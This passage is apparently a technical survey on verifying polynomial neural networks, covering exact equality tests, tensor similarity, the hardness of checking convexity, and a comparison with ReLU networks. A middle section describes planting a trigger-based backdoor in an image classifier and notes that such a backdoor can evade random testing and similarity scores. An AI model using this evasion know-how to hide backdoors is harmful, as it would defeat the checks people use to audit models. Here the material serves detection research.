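For example, at the point (3, 5), the quartics (x₁² − x₂²)² + (2x₁x₂)² and (x₁² + x₂²)² both equal 1156, which leaves remainder 45 modulo the prime 101. If a faulty copy of the first network computes 3x₁x₂ instead of 2x₁x₂, its output is 2281, which leaves remainder 59.

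If the outputs differ, the networks compute different functions, and anyone can verify this by evaluating both at the same point. If the outputs agree, the networks compute the same function unless the random draw missed a difference. Three bilinear layers give D = 8, so with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 the test misses a difference that remains after step 2 with probability at most 8/p, or less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Step 2 cannot detect a difference between f and g if p divides the numerator of every coefficient of f − g. Someone who knows p can choose weights that cause this. For example, a layer that computes x₁² in two units and sums them with weights 2⁶¹ and −1 outputs (2⁶¹ − 1)x₁², which is zero modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 at every input. The prime 2⁶¹ − 1 is convenient because reducing modulo it takes only shifts and additions, and it is a reasonable choice if nobody picked the weights to exploit it.

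Otherwise the verifier should draw the prime at random after receiving the networks. A nonzero whole number below 2ᴮ has at most B/60 prime factors above 2⁶⁰. In the three-layer MNIST network described earlier, with 32-bit weights, the numerators are below 2⁶⁵⁰⁸, so at most 108 such primes can hide a given difference by dividing its numerator. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ primes between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶¹, so one drawn at random from this range hides the difference with probability at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A second run with a new prime and a new point lowers the total chance of error below 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

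The test checks whether f and g are equal on all of space. Two different polynomials can agree everywhere on a sphere, but not if they come from bias-free networks of the same depth. In that case f − g is a homogeneous polynomial, and a homogeneous polynomial that is zero on a sphere is zero everywhere.

### What floating point changes

The same comparison would be unreliable in ordinary floating point. The polynomials (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) and x₁² − x₂² are equal, but at x₁ = 134,217,729 and x₂ = 134,217,728, double precision gives 268,435,457 for the first and 268,435,456 for the second. A tolerance would hide this error, but also real differences of the same size.

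The exact test counts even a rounding error in a single weight as a difference. If a unit squares its input, multiplying its incoming weights by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 should leave the function unchanged. But computers have to round 1/9, so the stored networks compute slightly different polynomials and fail the test. Multiplying by 2 and dividing by 4 is normally exact. The test therefore suits rewrites that reorder units or scale them by powers of two, but is of no use for retrained or compressed networks. Even two networks that pass may give slightly different outputs in use, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms.

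Comparing the weights directly, after undoing any reordering and rescaling, can miss equal functions. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, study when a network of power units is the only one of its shape that computes its function, up to reordering and rescaling. One of their conditions covers almost all choices of weights for 784 inputs, 256 squaring units and ten outputs. It doesn't cover squaring units with a single output, and

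x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)²

shows what can go wrong there. The units on the left are not reordered or rescaled versions of the ones on the right. Where the condition does hold, there are still rare exceptions, such as units with proportional incoming weights, and training might produce them.

### Removing the randomness

Nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time equality test for all arithmetic circuits, computations built from additions and multiplications. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) reports that the best known deterministic algorithms for general circuits take exponential time.

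For a fixed degree d, we can compute all the coefficients. Over a fixed finite field, this takes time of order s·tᵈ for a circuit of size s with t inputs. Chukhin and colleagues reduce this to s·tᵈ⁻¹ by evaluating the circuit only at points with at most d − 1 nonzero coordinates. If a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero at all these points, each of its terms must be a product of d different variables. Its partial derivatives then have degree d − 1, so at least one of them is nonzero at one of the points. A method closely related to backpropagation computes all the derivatives at once. The AI model GPT-6 Astra suggested this algorithm. With 784 inputs and degree eight, tᵈ⁻¹ is about 1.8 × 10²⁰, while the random test only has to run each network once.

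Some special circuits have faster deterministic tests. Shpilka and Tal (2026), in *Polynomial Identity Testing and Reconstruction for Depth-4 Powering Circuits of High Degree*, credit Saxena with a polynomial-time test for sums of powers of linear forms, which covers networks with one hidden layer of power units. Their own test works for sums of r powers of polynomials with few terms, but only when the exponent is at least of order r². A layer with hundreds of squaring units has exponent 2, which is far too small.

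Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved in 2004 that a general deterministic polynomial-time test would also imply one of two lower bounds (recounted in Andrews, Kush and Tell, 2025, *Polynomial-Time PIT from (Almost) Necessary Assumptions*). Either some problem solvable in nondeterministic exponential time has no Boolean circuits of polynomial size, or the permanent, which has the same terms as the determinant but all with plus signs, has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. Proving either lower bound seems out of reach of current methods.

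### A similarity score computed from the weights

Two networks from different training runs almost never compute exactly the same function, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues measure how similar they are. Their score, tensor similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the networks' symmetric tensors. For forms f and g with symmetric tensors A and B, it is

⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖·‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖² = ⟨A, A⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the score lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when f is a positive multiple of g.

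A variant replaces ⟨A, B⟩ with the average of f(x)g(x) over inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. For quadratic forms this average is 2⟨A, B⟩ + (tr A)(tr B), where tr A is the sum of the diagonal entries of A. For quartics it is

24⟨A, B⟩ + 72⟨τA, τB⟩ + 9(τ²A)(τ²B),

where τ sets two indices equal and sums over them, which turns a tensor with four indices into a matrix and a matrix into a number. The choice of inner product can matter a lot. The forms x₁² and x₂² have similarity 0 with the plain inner product and 1/3 with the Gaussian one.

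For one bilinear layer, the plain inner product takes only a few matrix multiplications. Let unit a of the first network have the weight vectors wₐ and vₐ, and unit b of the second network w_b and v_b. Compute

Sₐ_b = ½[(wₐ'Gw_b)(vₐ'Gv_b) + (wₐ'Gv_b)(vₐ'Gw_b)],

where G is the identity matrix. This is the inner product of the quadratics that the two units compute. If P₁ and P₂ are the readout matrices, then P₁SP₂' contains the inner product of each output of the first network with each output of the second, and the sum of its diagonal entries compares the networks as a whole. For deeper networks, this matrix takes the place of G in the next layer.

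Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the score on a network with one bilinear layer that classifies house numbers from SVHN. They planted a backdoor by adding a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and relabelling them as 9. The attack worked 96% of the time, while test accuracy on clean images was still 81%. They compared checkpoints from before and after the attack. The table gives the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between the two groups, so a larger number means a clearer separation.

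| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity shows which output changed and requires no knowledge of the diamond. However, it does require an earlier checkpoint known to be clean. Any training that changes the function lowers the score, so a drop is a reason to investigate but does not prove there is a backdoor.

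Real inputs are not Gaussian, which may also affect what the score means. In tests on one-layer networks with four inputs, the score's correlation with the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10.

### What changes with depth

With two or more layers, the recursion no longer computes the similarity defined above. Consider two networks that both compute x₁²x₂². One computes h = x₁x₂ in its first layer and h·h in its second. The other computes h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂² in its first layer and h₁h₂ in its second. The functions are identical, so the similarity should be 1. But the recursion starts with the inner products of x₁x₂ with x₁² and with x₂², which are both zero. This makes the second layer's matrix G zero, and so the final score is 0.

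The reason is that the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. Fully symmetrising a quartic's tensor means averaging over all 24 orders of its four indices, but the layer-by-layer version covers only eight. With three layers, it covers 128 of 40,320. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain in an appendix that they leave out the other orders because including them would require building the full tensor, so their guarantee that equal functions score 1 doesn't extend to deep networks. A score of exactly 1 still proves that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, but a lower score doesn't prove that they differ.

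Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues claim that their method reduces measuring similarity to "a solved algebraic problem". This is true for one layer. For deep networks, computing the fully symmetrised inner product is at least as hard as computing permanents. Let

f = (a₁'x)(a₂'x)...(a_D'x) and g = x₁x₂...x_D.

Expanding f gives one term in x₁x₂...x_D for each way to take a different variable from each factor. The coefficient of this monomial is therefore the permanent of the matrix with rows a₁', ..., a_D', and the inner product of f and g is this permanent divided by D!. A network with log₂ D bilinear layers can compute either product by multiplying intermediate results in pairs.

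Valiant proved that computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. A polynomial-time method would imply P = NP, and the best known methods take roughly 2ᴰ steps for a D-by-D matrix. Three layers can encode an 8-by-8 permanent, which is easy to compute, but seven layers can encode a 128-by-128 permanent, which would take these methods more than 10³⁸ steps.

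For networks with only a few layers, the number of terms matters more. If two networks each map the pixels to 256 dimensions, together they depend on at most 512 linear combinations of the pixels. Two-layer networks compute quartics, and a quartic in 512 variables has about 2.9 billion coefficients, so a large machine can still compare two of them exactly. Three-layer networks compute polynomials of degree eight, which have more than 10¹⁷ coefficients.

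An exact inner product would also give a deterministic equality test, since f = g exactly when ⟨A, A⟩ − 2⟨A, B⟩ + ⟨B, B⟩ = 0. Chukhin and colleagues use a similar sum of squared coefficients to test a restricted class of circuits with integer weights. Even for these circuits, the test reduces the exponent of the running time by only about a sixth compared with computing every coefficient.

This limitation affects the largest experiment of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues. They trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million weights on about 3.9 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity divided the training run into blocks with sharp boundaries, while the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. They judged this from plots of the scores and gave no summary number like those for the backdoor. Since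 a two-layer model's score can drop even when its function stays the same, some of the boundaries may reflect changes in how the weights are organised rather than in what the model computes.

Sampling can estimate the average difference without this problem. Averaging (f − g)² over N random Gaussian inputs gives an estimate whose standard error is at most 3ᴰ/√N times the true average. For degree four, about 660,000 inputs guarantee a standard error of at most 10%, and evaluating small networks on that many inputs takes little compute. For degree eight, the same guarantee requires 4.3 billion inputs, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

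### Average and worst-case difference

Two networks f and g can agree closely on average and still differ greatly at some inputs. Suppose f(x) − g(x) = c(u'x)⁴, where u is a unit vector and c is positive. If x is standard Gaussian, so is u'x, and its eighth power averages 105. The root-mean-square difference is therefore √105·c, or about 10c. In 784 dimensions, a standard Gaussian vector has length close to 28. On the sphere of that radius, the difference reaches 28⁴c = 614,656c at x = 28u.

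Testing random inputs will not reveal this, because fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ points on the sphere have at least half the maximum difference. The difference can also have little effect on the similarity score. If f has a root-mean-square output of 1,000c and is uncorrelated with the difference, the Gaussian similarity of f and g is 0.99995. A backdoor that responds to one specific pattern could have this form, so anyone making a claim about two networks should specify whether they agree exactly, on average or in the worst case.

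Bounding the worst difference between two networks f and g means maximising f − g and g − f over the domain. If each network has one bilinear layer and the domain is a sphere, the eigenvalues of the difference between their symmetric matrices give the exact worst difference. With more layers, the task is again the NP-hard problem of maximising a polynomial.

Some of the results showing that the 2-to-4 norm is hard to approximate even roughly assume the exponential time hypothesis. However, Chukhin and colleagues report that a new algorithm from OpenAI refutes this hypothesis by solving 3-SAT with n variables and a number of conditions proportional to n in 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps. These results still follow from the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes more than exp(nᶜ) steps for every c below 1, which the new algorithm doesn't contradict.

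The layer-by-layer recursion does give a cheap upper bound on the worst difference. If T is any tensor that represents f − g, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖T‖·|x|ᴰ.

This bound is valid for any such tensor, so incomplete symmetrisation can loosen it but can't make it wrong. Three runs of the recursion, for f with itself, g with itself and f with g, are enough to compute ‖T‖. If f consists of g plus separate units that compute c(u'x)⁴, the bound on the sphere is exact. If the extra units instead compute c|x|⁴ by squaring |x|², the bound is 784 times too high.

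Dooms and colleagues bound the error of their compression method in this norm by ‖T‖ ≤ ε‖A‖, where A is the tensor of the original network. Bounding the change in an output requires multiplying by |x|⁸, which is about 3.8 × 10¹¹ when |x| = 28, so this gives a useful worst-case bound only for extremely small ε. They removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions of a three-layer SVHN network without losing accuracy, and left a bound on the loss to future work.

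## Checking whether a polynomial network is convex

A descent run that finds no counterexample usually proves nothing. If the network's output is convex, however, every local minimum is global, so a single run is enough to prove a lower bound. A certificate of convexity is therefore useful, but deciding whether one exists for a two-layer network is NP-hard.

### What convexity gives a verifier

As with α-convexification, the tangent plane at the point where descent stops gives a proven lower bound on a convex function f over a box. On all of space a tilted plane has no minimum, but convex polynomials satisfy a stronger inequality, which Slot, Steurer and Wiedmer (2025) use in *Hesse's Redemption*. If f has degree d and H(a) is its Hessian at a, then for every x

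f(x) ≥ f(a) + ∇f(a)'(x − a) + (x − a)'H(a)(x − a)/(4d²).

For a quartic, let λ > 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of H(a) and let g be the length of the gradient at a. Minimising the right side gives f ≥ f(a) − 16g²/λ everywhere. If λ = 1 and g = 0.001, the true minimum is at most 0.000016 below f(a).

Slot and colleagues also gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for minimising a convex polynomial to any accuracy over a region defined by linear inequalities. None was known before, even for quartics on all of space, because no one had ruled out that the minimiser was extremely far away. A box limits this distance, but on all of space the minimiser of a non-convex polynomial can be that far away. For example, the quartic (x₁ − x₂²)² + ... + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ²)² + (xₙ − 2)² has its only minimum at a point with x₁ = 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹), a number with exponentially many digits. Slot and colleagues prove that a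 convex polynomial with a minimum has a minimiser whose distance from the origin has only polynomially many digits.

Convexity helps only with lower bounds. The MAX-CUT form Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 is convex, but finding its maximum on a box is NP-hard.

A classifier's margin is unlikely to be convex on all of space. If the margin of class c over class r in a bias-free network is a convex form f of even degree, then 0 = f(0) ≤ ½f(x) + ½f(−x) = f(x), so the network never scores r above c. Global convexity is more plausible for a network that outputs a quantity to be minimized, though a classifier's margin may be convex on a small box around one input.

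### One matrix or infinitely many

Convexity requires that u'H(x)u, the second derivative of f at x in the direction u, is never negative. One eigenvalue test is enough to check this for a single bilinear layer, but for a quartic the entries of H are quadratic in x, so H changes with x.

Take p = x₁⁴ + ax₁²x₂² + x₂⁴, whose Hessian has the rows

- (12x₁² + 2ax₂², 4ax₁x₂)
- (4ax₁x₂, 2ax₁² + 12x₂²)

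At (1, 0), the second derivative of p in the direction (0, 1) is 2a, so convexity requires a ≥ 0. At (1, 1), the second derivative in the direction (1, −1) is 24 − 4a, so convexity also requires a ≤ 6. For a = 7, p is a sum of squares with positive coefficients but isn't convex, so proving that an output is nonnegative does not prove that it is convex.

### From cliques to convexity

A 1992 list of open problems included Shor's question of how hard it is to decide whether a quartic is convex. Ahmadi and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from the clique problem that uses biquadratic forms as an intermediate step. A biquadratic form is a quartic b(x; y) in two groups of variables that is quadratic in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x.

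For a graph with n vertices and a whole number k, let

b(x; y) = (k − 1)|x|²|y|² − 2k Σ xᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ, summed over the edges.

This form, due to Ling and others, is nonnegative exactly when the graph has no clique larger than k. Let x and y have length 1, and let zᵢ = |xᵢyᵢ|. The zᵢ add up to at most 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the Motzkin–Straus theorem gives 2Σxᵢxⱼyᵢyⱼ ≤ 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. Setting xᵢ = yᵢ = 1/√ω on a largest clique and all other entries to 0 gives equality. The minimum of b over unit vectors x and y is therefore k/ω − 1.

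One can write b(x; y) as ½y'A(x)y, where the entries of A are quadratic in x, like those of a quartic's Hessian. But A may not be the Hessian of anything. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so in a Hessian the derivative of entry (1, 1) with respect to x₃ must equal the derivative of entry (1, 3) with respect to x₁. A matrix C(x) due to Choi violates this. Its rows are

- (x₁² + 2x₂², −x₁x₂, −x₁x₃)
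- (−x₁x₂, x₂² + 2x₃², −x₂x₃)
- (−x₁x₃, −x₂x₃, x₃² + 2x₁²)

and the two derivatives are 0 and −x₃.

Ahmadi and colleagues avoid the problem by adding terms to b instead of treating A as a Hessian. Let s(x) = Σxᵢ⁴ + Σxᵢ²xⱼ², where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j, and let γ be the largest absolute value of a coefficient in the mixed derivatives ∂²b/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ. Their quartic is

f(x, y) = b(x; y) + (n²γ/2)(s(x) + s(y)).

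It is convex exactly when b is nonnegative:

1. Suppose b is negative at some (x, y). Fix x and move along the points (x, ty). There f equals a constant plus t²b(x; y) plus a multiple of t⁴, so it curves downwards at t = 0. The added terms can't prevent this, because s(x) is constant along the line and s(ty) is proportional to t⁴.
2. Suppose b is nonnegative. In the direction (u, v), b contributes 2b(u; y) + 2b(x; v) to the second derivative, which is nonnegative, and mixed terms of the form ±2βuₖxᵢyⱼvₗ with 0 ≤ β ≤ γ. Each mixed term is at least −β(uₖ²xᵢ² + yⱼ²vₗ²). The added terms contribute at least n²γ(|u|²|x|² + |v|²|y|²), which is enough because no square is needed more than n² times.

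For a graph with one edge and k = 1, b is −2x₁x₂y₁y₂ and f is 4s(x) + 4s(y) − 2x₁x₂y₁y₂. At the points (1, 1, t, t), f equals 12 − 2t² + 12t⁴. Its value is 12 at t = 0 but about 11.94 at t = ±0.2, so f is not convex. This agrees with the theorem, since the graph has a clique of size 2.

A two-layer bilinear network can compute f. Its first layer forms the 3n products xᵢ², yᵢ² and xᵢyᵢ, and its second layer multiplies these in pairs.

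The problem is strongly NP-hard because the coefficients of f are whole numbers no larger than about 2n³. So unless P equals NP, there is no fast exact test even for networks whose weights have few digits.

### Stronger and weaker properties

If convexity is too hard to check, a verifier might try strict or strong convexity instead. The graph of a strictly convex function lies strictly below every chord except at the chord's endpoints, so the function has at most one minimiser. Strong convexity requires all eigenvalues of the Hessian to stay above some fixed positive number.

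Two properties weaker than convexity would also be useful. A function is pseudoconvex if ∇f(x)'(y − x) ≥ 0 always implies f(y) ≥ f(x). Every point with zero gradient is then a global minimum, which is enough for descent methods. A function is quasiconvex if the set where it is at most α is convex for every α. If every rival's margin over class c is quasiconvex, the region where no rival beats c is convex. So if no rival beats c at two inputs, none beats it anywhere on the segment between them.

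Ahmadi and colleagues determined the difficulty of all five properties on all of space.

| Property | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Odd degree from 3 | Even degree from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | never holds | polynomial time | never holds | strongly NP-hard |
| Strict convexity | never holds | polynomial time | never holds | strongly NP-hard |
| Convexity | always holds | polynomial time | never holds | strongly NP-hard |
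| Pseudoconvexity | always holds | polynomial time | polynomial time | strongly NP-hard |
| Quasiconvexity | always holds | polynomial time | polynomial time | strongly NP-hard |

The hardness results in the last column follow from the hardness of deciding whether a quartic form is convex. For strong and strict convexity, the reduction adds ½|x|² to a quartic form p, which adds 1 to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If p is convex, every eigenvalue of the new Hessian is at least 1, so the sum is strongly convex. If p is not convex, its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at some x. Moving to cx multiplies that eigenvalue by c², so for large c it stays negative after the 1 is added, and the sum is not convex.

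Every quasiconvex form p of even degree d is convex. Such a form is nonnegative, so N(x) = p(x)^(1/d) is defined, and it satisfies N(tx) = |t|N(x). Because p is quasiconvex, the set where N ≤ 1 is convex, which implies N(a + b) ≤ N(a) + N(b). N is therefore convex, and so is its d-th power p.

Quasiconvexity and pseudoconvexity, which are weaker than convexity, are easy to check at odd degree because so few polynomials have them. If p is quasiconvex and has odd degree, the sets where p ≤ α and where p ≥ α are both convex. The boundary between them must then be a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes for different α are parallel. So p(x) = h(ξ'x) for some vector ξ and some monotonic polynomial h in one variable. For p to be pseudoconvex, the derivative of h must also have no real root. For example, (x₁ + 2x₂)³ is quasiconvex but not pseudoconvex, while (x₁ + 2x₂)³ + x₁ + 2x₂ is both.

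The algorithm computes ξ from the ratios between the entries of the gradient, recovers h from d + 1 evaluations, and checks that h(ξ'x) equals p. For a network in factored form, the random equality test could do this last check. A trained network of odd degree will almost always fail this check, because passing requires its output to depend on a single linear combination of the inputs.

### SOS-convexity

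The tractable substitute, which Helton and Nie proposed, is SOS-convexity. It requires u'H(x)u to be a sum of squares in x and u together, and a semidefinite program can search for the squares. For p = x₁⁴ + ax₁²x₂² + x₂⁴, two certificates cover every convex case. At a = 0,

u'H(x)u = 12x₁²u₁² + 12x₂²u₂².

At a = 6, p equals ½(x₁ + x₂)⁴ + ½(x₁ − x₂)⁴, and

u'H(x)u = 6(x₁ + x₂)²(u₁ + u₂)² + 6(x₁ − x₂)²(u₁ − u₂)².

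For any a in between, p is a weighted average of these two polynomials, and averaging their certificates with the same weights proves that p is convex. When a = 2, p is (x₁² + x₂²)², the output of the first two-layer example.

Ahmadi and Parrilo (2011) show in *A Complete Characterization of the Gap between Convexity and SOS-Convexity* that two other definitions of SOS-convexity are equivalent to the usual one. One requires f(y) − f(x) − ∇f(x)'(y − x), the height of f above its tangent plane at x, to be a sum of squares in x and y. If x is a global minimiser, the gradient of f at x is zero, so f minus its minimum is a sum of squares. The ordinary SOS bound is therefore already exact when minimising these polynomials over all of space.

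The ordinary bound also needs a smaller program. For a quartic in n inputs, the Gram matrix for SOS-convexity has n(n + 1) rows, one for each uⱼ and each product xᵢuⱼ. With 784 inputs that is 615,440 rows, about twice as many as for the ordinary bound. But a verifier can reuse a convexity certificate, because it remains valid on every box and after adding any linear function to f.

Some convex polynomials are not SOS-convex. In *A convex polynomial that is not sos-convex*, Ahmadi and Parrilo (2009) gave the first example, a form of degree eight in three variables that they found by computer. Their later paper shows that convexity and SOS-convexity are equivalent for exactly the numbers of variables and degrees in Hilbert's classification, both for forms and for general polynomials. This doesn't follow from Hilbert's theorem, because u'H(x)u has twice as many variables as f.

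An exception among quartic forms in six variables uses Choi's matrix:

q(x, y) = |x|⁴ + |y|⁴ + ½y'C(x)y.

Choi proved that u'C(x)u is never negative but is not a sum of squares. At y = 0, the second derivative of q in the direction (0, u) equals u'C(x)u. If q were SOS-convex, setting the other variables to zero in its certificate would give a sum of squares for u'C(x)u. None exists, so q is not SOS-convex. A more careful version of step 2 above shows that q is still convex.

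Diagonally dominant Gram matrices make the test faster but stricter. Ahmadi and Hall (2015) introduce this version in *DC Decomposition of Nonconvex Polynomials with Algebraic Techniques* and prove that every polynomial is a difference of two polynomials that pass it. A linear program can find them. For example,

x₁⁴ + 7x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴ = 3.5(x₁² + x₂²)² − 2.5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴)

writes a nonconvex quartic as a difference of two convex ones. With 14 variables, their faster methods were about 250 times quicker than the SOS version, which did not run at all on their machine with 18.

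Such a decomposition f = g − h helps in the search for counterexamples. The convex–concave procedure replaces h with its tangent plane at the current point, minimises the resulting convex function, and repeats. No step raises f, but the procedure may stop at a point that isn't the global minimum, so it can't prove a lower bound.

### Convexity over a box

A verifier that works on a box only needs the polynomial to be convex on that box, and a cubic can be. The Hessian of x₁² + x₂² + x₁x₂² has rows (2, 2x₂) and (2x₂, 2 + 2x₁). Its entries are affine in x, so the Hessian at any point of a box is a weighted average of the Hessians at the corners, and it is enough to check the corners. When both variables lie between −½ and ½, the determinant is 1 or 5 at the corners and the diagonal entries are positive, so the cubic is convex. It is not convex when both variables range from −1 to 1, because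 the determinant at (−1, 1) is −4.

With n inputs, the box has 2ⁿ corners. Ahmadi and Hall (2018) prove in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* that the problem is strongly NP-hard for cubics and every higher degree, so no test runs in polynomial time on all instances unless P = NP. They start from MAX-CUT and build a matrix L(x), with entries affine in x, that has a negative eigenvalue somewhere on the box exactly when the graph has a cut of a given size. The cubic is ½y'L(x)y plus a large multiple of |x|² and a tiny multiple of |y|². As in the quartic proof, the added terms outweigh the mixed derivatives without cancelling a negative eigenvalue of L.

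Checking corners is not enough to prove that a quartic is convex. The second derivative of x⁴ − x² is 10 at both ends of the interval [−1, 1] but −2 at 0.

For α-convexification, VPN has to bound the eigenvalues of all matrices whose entries lie in given intervals. Ahmadi and Hall's proof also shows that deciding exactly whether any such matrix has a negative eigenvalue is strongly NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, a fast bound like VPN's must therefore be loose for some intervals.

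### Certifying a particular network

Suppose a solver has one fast procedure for proving convexity over a box and another for disproving it. Unless P equals NP, there are some cubics on which both fail. The solver may still succeed on a particular network, and several tests need little enough computation to try.

Sampling points is a sensible first step, because a single point where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue disproves convexity. If every unit squares its input and all weights after the first matrix are nonnegative, the network is convex by construction, because squares and nonnegative combinations of nonnegative convex functions are convex. Such a network is also SOS-convex. Checking the signs of the weights can miss a convex network, though, because the result depends on how the network is written. The first two-layer example computes the convex function (x₁² + x₂²)² as the sum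 of the squares of x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂, neither of which is convex, so it fails the sign test.

The smallest eigenvalue of H(z) is a good first check of whether a margin is convex near an input z. If it is positive, the margin is convex on some box around z, and interval bounds on the Hessian can prove this for a small enough box. If it is negative, the margin is not convex on any box with z in its interior.

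A narrow first layer makes the SOS-convexity test practical too. If a quartic depends on only ten linear combinations of the pixels, the Gram matrix has 110 rows instead of 615,440, and an ordinary semidefinite solver can handle it.

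## Polynomial networks compared with ReLU networks

People who want a network they can verify usually choose between polynomial networks and ReLU networks, which most verifiers were built for. Neither is easier for every task. The table compares the two. In it, a "counterexample" is an input at which a claimed bound on one output or margin fails.

| Task | Polynomial network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
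| Exact bound for one layer on a sphere | One eigenvalue computation | NP-hard |
| Deciding whether a counterexample exists on a box, one layer | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The same with two or more layers | ∃ℝ-complete | NP-complete |
| Length of exact numbers as depth grows | Can double with each layer | Grows by a roughly fixed amount per layer |
| Exact equality of two networks | One random evaluation, with a tiny chance of error | co-NP-complete |
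| Average output over Gaussian inputs | Exact and cheap for one or two layers | Exact formula for one layer, sampling beyond that |
| Tools | Research prototypes and general solvers | Mature verifiers with an annual competition |

### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

A ReLU unit is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, every unit computes a linear function, and the search for a counterexample becomes a linear program. For example, Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network with three units that computes the larger of two numbers:

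max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

Suppose we want to certify that the output stays below 0.9 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. If the first two units are active and the third is not, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and the output is x₁. A counterexample with this activation pattern only has to satisfy these inequalities, the input bounds and x₁ ≥ 0.9, as (1, 0) does.

The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues used the violating input as a quickly checkable certificate that a claim is false. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out a gap in this proof, which does not limit how many digits the input's real coordinates need. They use the list of active units as the certificate instead. A checker can build the linear program from this list and solve it in polynomial time. If a linear program on a box has a solution, it has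 one at a corner of its feasible region, and the coordinates of a corner are ratios of determinants with polynomially many digits. Every false claim about a ReLU network on a box therefore has a rational counterexample with polynomially many digits.

With k units there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, so verification takes polynomial time if k is bounded.

The MAX-CUT example shows why the general problem is NP-hard. It carries over to ReLU networks if each term (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4 is replaced with |xᵢ − xⱼ|/2, which one ReLU layer can compute because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). At the corners of the box from −1 to 1, both terms equal 1 for a cut edge and 0 otherwise. The new sum is also convex, so it reaches its maximum over the box at a corner, and that maximum is again the size of the largest cut.

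Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT instead and needed a small subnetwork that forces each input to be near 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange found that the original subnetwork also accepts other values, and replaced it with |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, avoids forcing the inputs by building a ReLU network whose maximum over all real inputs is the largest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment satisfies. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which barely more than 7/8 of them can, so it is also NP-hard to approximate this maximum to within a factor better than 7/8.

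Verifying ReLU networks also remains hard when random noise is added to their weights. Wurm reports a result by Soltanalian that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on ReLU networks with rounded Gaussian noise in their weights, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently.

### Counterexamples with too many digits

A single bilinear layer on a box also has short counterexamples. At the minimum of a quadratic margin, each pixel is at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or in between with a partial derivative of zero. The partial derivatives of a quadratic are linear, so once we know which group each pixel is in, a linear program finds the values of the in-between pixels.

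With two layers the partial derivatives are cubic, and this argument fails. Take the earlier chain of squares without its last term,

(2x₁ − 1)² + (x₂ − x₁²)² + ... + (xₘ − xₘ₋₁²)²

on the box from 0 to 1. The claim that it is always positive is false, but the only counterexample has x₁ = ½, x₂ = ¼, x₃ = 1/16 and so on. With 30 variables, the last coordinate has about 537 million binary digits. A cleverer description is possible here, but nobody knows a short and quickly checkable one that works for every polynomial network.

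The reachability problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies given linear constraints produces an output that satisfies other linear constraints. In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) proves that this problem is NP-complete for every piecewise linear activation function with rational coefficients that is not linear, and ∃ℝ-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. Because the problem allows many conditions on the outputs, even one layer can encode a system of quadratic equations. For a single margin on a box, the complexity rises from NP to ∃ℝ at the second layer.

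The two kinds of network also differ in how much it helps to have few nonlinear units. Pardalos and Vavasis proved in 1991 that minimising x₁ − x₂² under linear constraints, which may involve further variables, is NP-hard. The problem is therefore hard even with one squaring unit, whereas it can be solved in polynomial time with any fixed number of ReLU units. This difference disappears when the input region is a box, because a fixed number of product units then reduces the problem to a region with few dimensions and polynomially many faces, which real algebra can handle in polynomial time.

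If the verifier accepts a small tolerance, the difference between NP and ∃ℝ matters less. Suppose a polynomial margin is either nonnegative on the whole box or at most −δ somewhere. For a fixed number of layers, rounding a violating input to polynomially many digits keeps the margin negative, so distinguishing the two cases is in NP, as it is for ReLU networks. The problem remains NP-hard because cut sizes are whole numbers, and a tolerance of ½ is too small to confuse them.

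### The sphere favours products

On the unit sphere, a single layer of ReLU units is already NP-hard to bound. Take a graph and give the network one input per edge. For each vertex i, let aᵢ'x be the sum of the inputs on its edges, where each edge counts with a plus sign at one end and a minus sign at the other. The output is

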